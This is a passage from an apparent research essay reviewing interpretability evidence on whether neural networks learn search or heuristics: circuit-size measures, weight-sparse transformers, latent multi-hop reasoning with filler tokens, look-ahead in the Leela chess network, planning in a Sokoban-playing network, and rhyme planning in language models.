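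The choice of ε can reverse a comparison. In an earlier example, 100 chess rules took 1,000 gates, while a search took 200 and was useless unless all 200 worked. If researchers accept no errors, the search is smaller. But if they accept failure on 10 percent of positions, and the 15 most useful rules cover the other 90 percent, the rules need only 150 gates, while the search still needs 200.

The count also depends on what replaces an ablated part's output. Gao and colleagues used the part's average output over ordinary training text. Under this rule, a part whose output never changes doesn't count, because freezing it at its average makes no difference, but it may count if the replacement is zero. One of their circuits has a part whose output is nearly constant. Freezing it raised the loss on ordinary text by 0.000026 per token, and zeroing it raised the loss by 0.000147, more than five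 times as much.

Researchers can also swap in the part's output from a similar prompt that has a different answer. This method misses any part that does the same thing on both prompts. In one task, the model had to remember whether a variable held a set or a string. Both prompts in each pair used the same variable name, so swapping would have missed the parts that copy the name, even though the task needs them.

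Backup parts distort the count further. Suppose two attention heads copy the same information and either is enough. If researchers removed one head at a time, the behavior would survive each removal, so neither head would appear necessary. Yet the smallest sufficient set contains one head, and the intact network runs both. If the backup head becomes active only when the main one is missing, removing the main head also changes the computation that researchers are trying to measure.

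### Circuits in weight-sparse transformers

In an ordinary network, most neurons take part in many computations, so even a simple behavior seems to need many parts. Gao and colleagues at OpenAI reduced this overlap by training small transformers whose weights were mostly zero. After each update, they kept only the largest weights in every matrix and set the rest to zero. In the sparsest models, about one weight in 1,000 was nonzero.

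They trained the models on Python code and tested them on 20 tasks, each a choice between two ways to continue a program. They counted the nodes and edges in each circuit. A node is a neuron, a single channel of an attention head, or a point where a layer reads from or writes to the residual stream. An edge is a nonzero weight between two nodes. For example, a neuron that reads one number from the stream and writes one back makes a circuit of three nodes (the read, the neuron and the write) and two edges.

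| Task | What the circuit does | Size |
|---|---|---|
| Close a string with the matching quotation mark | Detects the opening mark and its type, then copies the type | 12 nodes, 9 edges |
| Close a flat or a nested list | Averages the open brackets so far, then applies a threshold | 7 nodes, 4 edges |
| Recall whether a variable is a set or a string | Links the variable's name to its value, then looks up the name | 7 attention channels in two heads |

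The list circuit is this small only because Gao and colleagues simplified it by hand. Layers 2 and 3 both write the nesting depth to the same place in the residual stream, and layer 3 seems mainly to amplify layer 2's signal. They removed layer 3's contribution and scaled up layer 2's to compensate. In all, they left out 11 attention channels and 48 neurons, so the circuit has either 7 nodes or about 66, depending on whether we count the redundant nodes. They warn that rescaling can also hide parts that do other work.

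The simplified circuit still predicted the full model's mistakes. The circuit averages over all earlier tokens, so a long list should dilute the signal from the brackets. The full model did fail on long nested lists, as did ordinary models of similar ability.

The string circuit takes two steps, one in the first layer's MLP and one in an attention head in layer 10. The answer couldn't be read with the logit lens before layer 10, so a measure based on the layer where an answer settles would rate this tiny circuit as slow.

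At the same loss on ordinary text, the sparse model's circuits were about one-sixteenth the size of a dense model's. Ordinary training doesn't produce such small circuits, which is evidence against a strong natural pressure to use few parts. Training the sparse models on more text lowered their loss but generally made their circuits larger. However, a dense network may carry out an equally simple computation spread over many neurons, in which case counting neurons would overstate how much computation it uses.

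With the total number of weights fixed, a sparser model has smaller circuits but predicts worse. Making the model larger improves this trade-off, but sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much compute as dense models of similar ability. Gao and colleagues also had trouble keeping sparse models interpretable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights. A follow-up, *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026), reports that a substantial fraction of the nonzero weights can be explained individually, which isn't true of dense models.

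### Questions that a model has to answer immediately

Researchers can test much larger models, including closed ones, by asking for an answer without written reasoning. If a question takes three dependent steps and the model answers correctly straight away, it must have carried out those steps, or some substitute for them, without writing them out.

Greenblatt (2026), in *Recent LLMs can do 2-hop and 3-hop latent no-CoT reasoning*, used questions that require chaining facts together. One two-step question was which element's atomic number equals the age at which Tesla died. He chose questions with many possible answers, so always guessing the most common one would be right less than 5 percent of the time. In some runs, he added the numbers from 1 to 300 after the question as filler tokens, which contain no information about the problem.

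| Model | Two steps | Two steps, with filler | Three steps | Three steps, with filler |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 46% | 60% | 18% | 34% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 17% | 31% | 5% | 7% |

The much older GPT-4 got 9.7 percent of two-step questions and 3.9 percent of three-step questions right, and every model was at or near chance on four-step questions. Missing knowledge doesn't explain the failures, because Claude Opus 4.5 got 99.7 percent of the single steps right, and 96.8 percent of the full questions right when it could reason in writing.

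These scores depend on how well the model recalls the facts as well as on the length of the chain. When Greenblatt put tables of the relevant facts in the prompt and repeated the problem, Opus 4.5 answered every two-step and three-step question correctly and more than 75 percent of the four-step ones. The number of steps was the same, so much of the difficulty must lie in recalling facts from the weights. Opus 4's two-step score also rose from 31 to 52 percent on a set of better-known facts.

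A model can also reach the right answer by a shortcut. Yang, Kassner and colleagues (2025), in *Do Large Language Models Perform Latent Multi-Hop Reasoning without Exploiting Shortcuts?*, give the example of asking which country hosted the Summer Olympics in the year Scarlett Johansson was born. A model that has often seen her name near "United States" could answer without working out the year, so they excluded questions whose starting point and answer might have appeared together in the training text.

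*Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning* (2024) ruled out memorization by teaching models invented facts. The models failed to combine two invented facts but could succeed when one was real. Greenblatt used real facts and tried to choose unrelated ones, which makes shortcuts unlikely but can't exclude them.

Gemini 3 Pro's scores are also less certain because users can't switch off its reasoning. Greenblatt counted any response that came with reasoning as wrong. He estimates a slightly less than 10 percent chance that hidden reasoning significantly inflated the scores.

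### More positions but no more layers

*Let's Think Dot by Dot* (Pfau, Merrill and Bowman, 2024) noted that filler tokens did not improve the performance of two earlier models, Claude 2 and GPT-3.5, on common benchmarks. Small transformers could learn to use filler tokens, but only with training designed for the purpose.

Newer models benefit without such training. Greenblatt found this on math problems before he tested chains of facts. Repeating the question works about as well. With no examples in the prompt, five repeats raised Opus 4.5's score from 64.7 to 84.7 percent on problems that involve adding two recalled numbers.

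*Not All LLM Reasoning is Visible in the Chain-of-Thought* (Baherwani, Goldstein and Panda, 2026) tested 13 models on multiplying four-digit numbers and on arithmetic problems based on Greenblatt's, with five to seven nested operations. The filler was a count from 1 to 100. The table gives accuracy without and with filler for six of the models.

| Model | Nested arithmetic (%) | Multiplication (%) |
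|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 61.7 → 91.7 | 65.7 → 72.8 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 45.8 → 57.0 | 71.8 → 81.8 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 51.0 → 61.7 | 96.0 → 97.0 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 34.5 → 32.7 | 70.6 → 77.9 |
| Qwen3-235B | 11.0 → 9.7 | 69.6 → 69.2 |
| GPT-5.5 | 99.8 → 99.9 | 98.5 → 100.0 |

GPT-5.5 performs so close to perfectly on these tasks that they can no longer measure its limits. The results for Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.5 are also less reliable because their providers don't let researchers write the beginning of the model's answer, which may introduce selection effects.

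Filler tokens give a model more computation but not a longer chain of steps. At each layer, attention can use only what earlier tokens had computed by the previous layer, so passing a result from one filler token to the next takes one layer. In an 80-layer model, any path from the question through the filler to the answer goes through at most 80 layers, however many filler tokens there are.

Llama 3.1 70B needs about 141 trillion operations for a prompt of 1,000 tokens, and 300 filler tokens would add about 42 trillion. Filler hardly changes a model's opaque serial depth. If the model wrote 300 tokens of reasoning instead, each could depend on the final output of the one before, and the chain of dependent computation could grow to about 24,000 layers.

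Theoretical results support this. *Exact Expressive Power of Transformers with Padding* (2025) proves that transformers with a fixed number of layers and a polynomial amount of filler can solve exactly the problems in TC⁰, the class solvable by circuits of fixed depth and polynomial size whose gates can count. *Pause Tokens Strictly Increase the Expressivity of Constant-Depth Transformers* (2025) likewise describes filler as making computation wider and written reasoning as making it deeper.

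The gain on chains of facts therefore can't come from a longer chain of computation. Perhaps the extra positions give a model several parallel attempts at recalling each fact. They could also help a parallel search that needs more space. In the earlier puzzle, the network could place each of the 64 outcomes at its own filler position and score them all with one set of weights.

*Reading Between the Dots* (Brauer, Mayrink Verdun and Marks, 2026) examined what models compute at filler positions. On small systems of equations, filler raised DeepSeek V3's accuracy from 31 percent to as much as 61 percent. Without filler, the intermediate values appeared in the logit lens one after another, layer by layer, at the answer position. With 25 dots of filler, the same values appeared in the same order by layer but were spread across the dots. When the model wrote out its reasoning, each value appeared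 just before the model wrote it. This comparison covers only one task, but it fits the idea that filler widens a computation without lengthening it.

The content at the filler positions also affects the answer. In another task, the model added two recalled numbers, such as the atomic numbers of tungsten and carbon. Brauer and colleagues copied stored attention data at the filler positions from one question to another that differed in one of the numbers. When the model answered the second question, the answer to the first moved up 70 places in its ranking of possible tokens. Copying only the 12 positions where the first number was often readable with the lens moved that answer up 65 places, while copying the other 41 positions moved it up 12 places.

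A gain from filler tokens doesn't by itself measure the computation a problem needs, because the gain may not come from extra work on the problem. When Baherwani and colleagues prevented Qwen3-235B's filler tokens from reading anything before them, the gain on multiplication without examples remained. Those tokens couldn't have computed anything about the numbers, but they may have changed how the model distributed its attention.

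### Two ways to add two numbers

Measures of depth, parts and behavior can give conflicting results even for simple addition. Suppose a network adds two-digit numbers with a lookup table in its first layer. The table has one unit for each of the 100 × 100 = 10,000 possible pairs of numbers, and each unit writes the sum of its pair.

Another network adds digit by digit. In layer 1, it uses 100 units, one for each pair of final digits, to find the last digit of the answer and whether to carry a one. In layer 2, it uses 200 units, two for each pair of first digits (one with a carry and one without), to find the remaining digits.

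| Measure | Lookup table | Digit by digit |
|---|---|---|
| Layers until the answer is complete | 1 | 2 |
| Units needed for all questions | 10,000 | 300 |
| Units active on one question | 1 | 2 |
| Immediate accuracy on two-digit sums | 100% | 100% |
| Longest numbers with 80 layers and 1 million units | 3 digits | 80 digits |

The table is faster if we count layers or active units, but the digit-by-digit method is far smaller. Asking for immediate answers to two-digit sums wouldn't distinguish the two. With longer numbers, the table would run out of units after three digits, and the digit-by-digit method would look more capable even though it takes more layers.

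The size of the circuit also depends on the test questions. If researchers pruned the networks on only 50 of the sums, the table would need 50 units. The other network could need up to 100, because each sum uses one unit in each of its two layers. With a small test set, memorization can therefore have the smaller circuit, even when the general method needs far fewer units for the whole task.

### Comparing search and heuristics at equal loss

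Premise 2 is that search uses more computation than heuristics that perform equally well. To test it, researchers would need two networks with the same architecture and the same loss on the same task, one that searches and one that uses heuristics. Ordinary training might not produce such a pair, so they would probably have to build it.

The puzzle with 64 outcomes would be a suitable task. Researchers could train one network with an extra loss that makes certain layers hold a score for each outcome. They could train the other to reproduce the intermediate features of a set of rules already fitted to the puzzle. They would then drop the extra losses and train both networks to match the same teacher's move probabilities. Training would stop when the two networks had equal loss on new puzzles and agreed on nearly all of them.

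The next step would be to check that each network still used the intended algorithm. If researchers raised the stored score of one outcome, the searching network should switch to the move that leads to that outcome. The rule-based network should have no outcome scores to change, but altering one of its features should change its move according to its rules.

They could then price both networks by each measure:

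- the depth at which the answer settles, and the effect of skipping each layer
- the smallest sufficient circuit, at several error limits and with more than one kind of ablation
- the number of active units, both on average and on the hardest puzzles
- the weight norm, and the room that the computation takes up in the residual stream
- immediate accuracy on larger puzzles, with and without filler.

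Suppose that, over many pairs trained from different starting weights, the searches settle at layer 13 and need 2,000 parts, while the rules settle at layer 9 and need 5,000. Premise 2 would then be true for depth and false for circuit size. Training would favor the rules only if it pushed toward less depth, since a push toward smaller circuits would favor the searches.

Differences in how the researchers built the networks could distort the result. The extra losses might leave one network with more useless parts than the other, so researchers should keep training and measuring until the measured computation stops changing. Pruning might also find a smaller circuit for the rules only because a search is more fragile, and so harder to prune step by step. Researchers could check this by starting to prune each network from the parts they deliberately built. They should also repeat the experiment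 on puzzles with fewer regularities, because Vendrov expects search to be about as efficient as heuristics on those puzzles.

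## Search found inside fixed-depth networks

Without building a special pair of networks, researchers can check whether ordinary training ever produces search by looking inside networks that already do well at tasks where search would help, such as chess and route-finding puzzles. Some of these networks look ahead within a fixed number of layers. Others seem to rely on large collections of small rules, and at least one does both.

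### What counts as evidence of search

A probe is a small classifier that researchers train to predict something from a network's activations. If a probe can predict a chess network's move after next, the activations contain information about that move. But the probe may have computed the move from the board position stored in the activations. Researchers can check this by training the same probe on a network with random weights. The network may also never use the information, so researchers have to change the activations and see whether the network's behavior changes to match.

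Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024), in *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, found a large gap between how well probes predict and how much the network uses the information they detect. Sokoban is a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto targets and can't pull them back, so a careless push can make a level impossible. The researchers trained several probes on a network that plays it, edited the activations to change each probe's prediction, and counted how often the network's actions changed to match.

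| What the probe predicts | Prediction score (F1, out of 100) | Edits that changed the action as intended |
|---|---|---|
| Direction in which each box will move | 86.4 | 49.3% |
| Next box the player will push | 74.2 | 5.5% |
| Direction in which the player will move | 72.3 | 7.1% |
| Next target the player will fill | 54.3 | 4.6% |

The probe for the next box predicted fairly well, but editing what it read almost never changed the action. The network may still use the information. A follow-up, *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues, 2025), found that such probes also give weight to activations that only correlate with the plan. Editing the right activations directly raised the success rate for the player's movements from 20.7 to 53.2 percent, on a measure that accepts any alternative action.

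To show that a chess network searches, researchers need evidence that its scores for legal moves depend on what would happen after more than one of those moves. Finding a score for every legal move isn't enough, because rules can produce those scores. Finding a plan that drives behavior isn't enough to show search either. In the 2024 paper, Taufeeque and colleagues define a plan as a sequence of future actions, and a set of rules could produce one without comparing it with anything.

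### Look-ahead in Leela

Leela Chess Zero is a chess engine that combines a neural network with a search program. *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (Jenner, Kapur et al., 2024) studies the network without the search program. The network takes a position and gives a probability for every legal move in a single forward pass. It has 15 layers and 109 million parameters and treats each of the 64 squares as a token. It learned to match the results of searches that an earlier version of the engine had run, so look-ahead could lower its loss.

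Jenner and colleagues wanted positions where simple rules would give the wrong move. They started with 900,000 puzzles from the website Lichess, each with a single winning move, and discarded those that a smaller, weaker network could solve and those that Leela could not. This left 22,500 puzzles, or 2.5 percent. They count both players' moves, so the 1st move is Leela's, the 2nd is the opponent's reply and the 3rd is Leela's follow-up.

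Their main method was activation patching, which copies activations from one run of a network into another. For each puzzle, they made a slightly different board, for example by removing a piece. They chose changes that had a large effect on Leela's preferred move but little effect on the weaker network's. They then copied the activations for one square at one layer from the changed board's run into the original run.

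If Leela looks ahead, the square where the 3rd move will land should matter when it chooses the 1st. Patching that square at layer 10 lowered the log odds of the correct 1st move by 1.88 on average, enough to cut a probability of 50 percent to 13 percent. The researchers also recorded the largest effect of patching any other square, excluding the square that had changed and the one where the 1st move lands. This averaged only 0.55, enough to cut 50 percent to 37 percent.

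They also found an attention head in layer 12 that often carries information from the 3rd move's square back to the 1st move's square. The head has 64 × 64 = 4,096 attention weights, one for each pair of squares. Setting only the weight between those two squares to zero lowered the log odds of the correct move by more than 1.5 in over 10 percent of puzzles. Setting the other 4,095 to zero together had a much smaller effect.

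Other heads follow the moves of a knight, bishop or rook. When Jenner and colleagues stopped the heads for the relevant piece from carrying information away from the third move's square, the log odds fell by at least 1.5 in 60 percent of the longer puzzles. A probe predicted the third move's destination square with 92 percent accuracy, compared with 15 percent for the same probe on a random network.

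The interventions make this good evidence that Leela uses information about a future move. Jenner and colleagues acknowledge four limits:

- They can't describe exactly how the look-ahead works.
- They followed a single line of play, so they didn't test whether Leela compares alternatives.
- They chose unusually complex positions.
- Chess may favor look-ahead more than other tasks do.

The filtering also favored sacrifices. In 83 percent of the remaining puzzles, compared with 47 percent before filtering, the opponent's reply lands on the same square as Leela's first move, usually to capture the piece there. The results were weaker on puzzles without this pattern.

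### More moves and more than one line

*Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (Cruz, 2025) extended these tests to the 5th and 7th moves. Probes were less accurate for more distant moves. Accuracy for the 7th move was low, but still better than on a random network.

The mechanism depended on the type of puzzle. The head in layer 12 mattered most when the opponent captured on the square of Leela's 1st move. It also mattered more when the line ended in checkmate. When the first three moves landed on three different squares, no single head had a strong effect. This looks more like several mechanisms for different kinds of tactics than one general search procedure, although the layer 12 head also carried information back from the 5th and 7th moves.

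Cruz also tested whether Leela follows more than one line, using 609 puzzles with two roughly equally good first moves. Leela gave each of the two moves a probability of about one-half. Patching the square of one line's third move often raised the odds of the other line's first move.

Leela's probabilities have to add up to one, so anything that weakens one line strengthens the other. The result doesn't require the network to compare the lines in a separate step. But if each move's score depends on a follow-up, and the network picks the move with the higher score, it is doing a very small search. Cruz is more cautious and says that the experiments can't distinguish planning from sophisticated pattern matching. A rule that recognizes a familiar mating pattern might also depend on the square where the final move lands.

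More recently, Lin, Jin and colleagues replaced Leela's attention and MLP parts with sparse versions that are easier to interpret. Their results, in *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer* (2026), also suggest that Leela considers possibilities in parallel. We would expect a search that fits into 15 layers to be parallel.

### When rules override the look-ahead

Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025), in *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, adapted the logit lens to read Leela's preferred move after every layer. They then played the versions read out at different layers against one another. The layers are numbered 0 to 14.

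| Move read after | Playing strength (Elo rating) |
|---|---|
| The input | 351 |
| Layer 5 | 993 |
| Layer 10 | 1,082 |
| Layer 11 | 1,117 |
| Layer 12 | 1,356 |
| Layer 13 | 1,670 |
| Layer 14 | 2,268 |

The last three layers supply about 60 percent of the total gain. The rise begins at the same layer as the head that carries information back from future moves, which fits the idea that look-ahead improves the network's play. But Leela uses post-norm, and late layers also contributed more in the small post-norm language model that Sun and colleagues tested. Some of the late gain could therefore come from the architecture.

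In one puzzle, the top-ranked move was a greedy capture after the early layers, then a check, and only at the end the correct knight sacrifice. In many others, the correct move ranked first in a middle layer but then dropped from first place. Using nearly the same filters as Jenner and colleagues, Sandmann and colleagues found 8,648 of these "forgotten" puzzles, compared with 23,601 that Leela solved. About half of the forgotten puzzles end in checkmate.

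Look-ahead still worked in these positions. Patching, removing the attention weight and probing gave results similar to those on solved puzzles, though somewhat weaker. The correct move was usually a check or capture, and 87 percent of the puzzles involved a sacrifice. In 68 percent, the network chose a quiet move instead.

The researchers suspected that learned rules in favor of safe play were overriding the result. They tested this by shifting the activations at layer 13 in a direction that reduces Leela's tendency to guard against the opponent's threats. With this change, Leela solved 71.7 percent of the forgotten puzzles. On a general set of 10,000 puzzles, the same change fixed 519 of Leela's failures and caused 129 new ones.

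The training objective doesn't directly explain the mistakes. When Sandmann and colleagues ran the search that normally supplies Leela's training targets, it put an average of 93 percent of its weight on the correct move. Positions like these probably never came up in training, where safe moves were usually good.

These puzzles matter for the speed-prior argument because saving computation can't explain why the network followed its heuristics. It had already done the look-ahead, and overriding it took more computation in the final layers. So, at least in Leela, heuristics can determine the answer for reasons other than the amount of computation search requires.

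*Increasing Skill Level Recruits Deeper Attention Layers in a Frozen Chess Transformer* (2026) reports that a chess network with fixed weights relies on deeper attention layers at higher skill levels, and compares this with human experts, who plan further ahead than beginners. This result is also hard to interpret, because the deeper layers might be looking ahead or applying more complex rules.

### Planning in Sokoban

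The most detailed account of a learned planning algorithm is of DRC, a network that plays Sokoban. DRC is recurrent, so it isn't a fixed-depth network in quite the same sense as Leela. It applies three layers three times before each move, for nine layers of computation. It then carries its activations over to the next move, so a plan can develop over many moves.

Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, require a planning network to form plans, evaluate them by predicting their consequences, and act on them. They trained probes to predict, for each square, whether the player would step onto it and whether a box would leave it, and in which direction. The predictions formed routes that grew forward from boxes and backward from targets, several at a time, and sometimes changed when they ran into an obstacle.

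To test whether DRC used these routes, Bush and colleagues built levels with a short route, which DRC normally took, and a long one. They then added the probe's vectors to the last layer's activations to mark the short route as unused and point toward the long one. The player took the long route in 98.8 percent of attempts, compared with 27.8 percent with random vectors. When the two routes were for a box, the rates were 80.6 and 4.1 percent.

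Taufeeque and colleagues found in 2024 that DRC's plans could predict box movements up to 50 steps ahead, but they doubted, with low confidence, that the network was searching. They couldn't find a stored value for each plan, and the benefit of extra thinking time didn't follow the number of positions that a standard search algorithm would examine.

The 2025 follow-up gives a stronger case for search, because Taufeeque and colleagues traced much of the algorithm through the weights. DRC stores routes in 59 channels, and a high value at a square means a box or the player will move in a particular direction from there. The weights between channels extend each route square by square. When a route hits a wall, negative values spread back along it and erase its last steps, which lets another route replace it. If two routes remain, each suppresses the other until only the one with higher values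 is left. When the researchers cut the connections that cause this suppression, both routes stayed active.

This process generates alternatives, rejects bad ones and selects a winner, so it fits the definition of search used here reasonably well. Taufeeque and colleagues also call DRC a mesa-optimizer in Hubinger and colleagues' sense, partly because the values it assigns to routes differ from the training reward. The reward penalizes every step, but the values don't include a route's length. DRC still tends to choose short routes, because they connect a box to a target in fewer rounds of computation and so get a head start. This preference for speed is between plans inside one network, so it doesn't show that training favors fast algorithms.

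DRC also takes extra time to compute, even though each move reduces its reward by 0.1 points. The player often walks in a circle at the start of a level, and according to Taufeeque and colleagues' 2024 study, the plan changes 60 percent faster during these circles than at other times. The extra time probably lets DRC finish a plan before making a push it can't undo. So a small time penalty didn't eliminate longer computation when it improved the result.

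Planning may not require recurrence. Bush and colleagues report evidence of planning in a ResNet that plays Sokoban, and Taufeeque and colleagues found a plan in another such ResNet that affected its actions. A ResNet is a feedforward network, so it has to do any planning within its fixed stack of layers.

### Rhymes planned in advance

Language models might also benefit from planning within a forward pass. For example, a model writing the second line of a rhyming couplet is helped by knowing the last word before it chooses the others. Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) found in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* that Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small Anthropic model, does something like this. Features for possible rhyming words became active at the line break, before the model wrote the second line. When the researchers suppressed one word's features and activated another's, the line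 ended differently. The same change at other positions had no effect.

This passes the causal test for a plan, but it's less clear that it involves search. Several candidate words were active at once, yet a rule that activates words with the right sound would also produce them, without predicting the line each would lead to.

The ability appears to vary between models. *Where's the Plan?* (Ma and Rui, 2026) tested Qwen3, Gemma 3 and Llama 3 models of more than ten sizes. In all three families, probes could read the coming rhyme at the line break, and the signal was stronger in larger models. But patching the activations there showed that only Gemma 3 27B relied on them.

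*What's the plan?* (2026) reports that steering, which means adding a chosen vector to a model's activations, can change the rhyme in many different models. The position may explain much of the difference. *Where's the Plan?* cites a steering study in which most open models of up to 30 billion parameters kept the relevant information at the last word of the first line. A model can attend to that word when it produces the rhyme, so it doesn't have to choose the rhyme in advance.

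A stricter test is whether a planned word also affects the words before it. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026) used prompts such as "Someone who handles financial records is", after which a model that has already planned "accountant" should write "an" rather than "a". Of five Qwen3 models, only those with at least 14 billion parameters consistently succeeded on simple tasks of this kind.

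*(How) Do LLMs Plan in One Forward Pass?* reports that models often identify a rhyme early, but that planning a whole line is much harder and even large models seldom plan far ahead. The trend with size fits the expectation that limits on computation matter less as networks grow. But larger models have also learned more words and predict better overall, so the trend doesn't isolate how much computation planning takes.

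### Networks made of many small rules

Some networks solve a task without using the simple, general algorithm that exists for it. *Arithmetic Without Algorithms* (2024), by Nikankin and colleagues, argues that language models do arithmetic with a "bag of heuristics". For example, one neuron in layer 30 responds to sums whose result is between 4 and 6, and the numbers it promotes most strongly include 5.

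Rules like this can be accurate in combination. Suppose a model has to add 47 and 38. One rule raises the score of every answer from 80 to 89, and another raises the score of every answer that ends in 5. Neither rule singles out the correct answer alone, but only 85 gets both increases. The rules can also run in parallel, so adding more of them doesn't necessarily require more layers.

Othello-GPT, an eight-layer transformer, is a similar example. It reads the moves so far in a game of Othello and predicts which moves are legal, which depends on the current board. *OthelloGPT learned a bag of heuristics* (2024) found evidence that the model works out the board using many independent rules, each covering a small part of it, rather than by replaying the game one move at a time. The researchers couldn't rule out a more compact algorithm running alongside the rules.

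Strong play can also depend on familiar positions. According to *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess* (2025), the transformer trained on Stockfish's evaluations is rated 2750 in standard chess but plays closer to amateur level in Chess960, which shuffles the pieces at the start. This drop doesn't rule out search. General look-ahead should still work on a shuffled board, but a searching network also needs rules to score the positions it reaches, and those rules may fail there.

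Neither arithmetic nor Othello-GPT's task requires search. A general method for addition doesn't compare candidates, and Othello-GPT only has to recognize legal moves, not find good ones. These results show that training can produce many rules where a short algorithm exists, but not that it would produce rules instead of a search that worked equally well.

### Causes other than cost

The Leela and DRC results rule out the claim that training can never produce look-ahead or search within a limited number of layers, but they are compatible with a weaker preference for heuristics. Jenner and colleagues chose puzzles that a weaker network failed, so look-ahead wasn't competing with heuristics that performed equally well. Training may have produced look-ahead because it lowered the loss, despite some pressure against the computation it requires.

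Finding heuristics in a network also doesn't show that training favored them because they need less computation. The training data may not reward anything else, as with Othello-GPT. The data may also reward a rule so consistently that it overrides a better calculation in unusual positions, as the preference for safe play does in Leela.

Gradient descent may also find the rules sooner, since each one can lower the loss before the network has learned the others. Search is easier to learn in Sokoban than on Xu and colleagues' star-shaped graphs, because the network earns a point for each box it places on a target. Leela's targets may help in a similar way, since they give a probability for every move, and a network can match them better by looking even a short distance ahead. These differences could explain why search appeared in some networks and not in others, even if it needed the same amount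 of computation in all of them.

One commenter on *OthelloGPT learned a bag of heuristics* argued that Othello-GPT's rules may be close to the best solution its architecture allows. A rule that applies anywhere on the board still has to run for each square, and repeating it may take as much of the network as storing a separate rule for every square. If so, the general rule would save little room, and training could produce the separate rules without any preference for speed.
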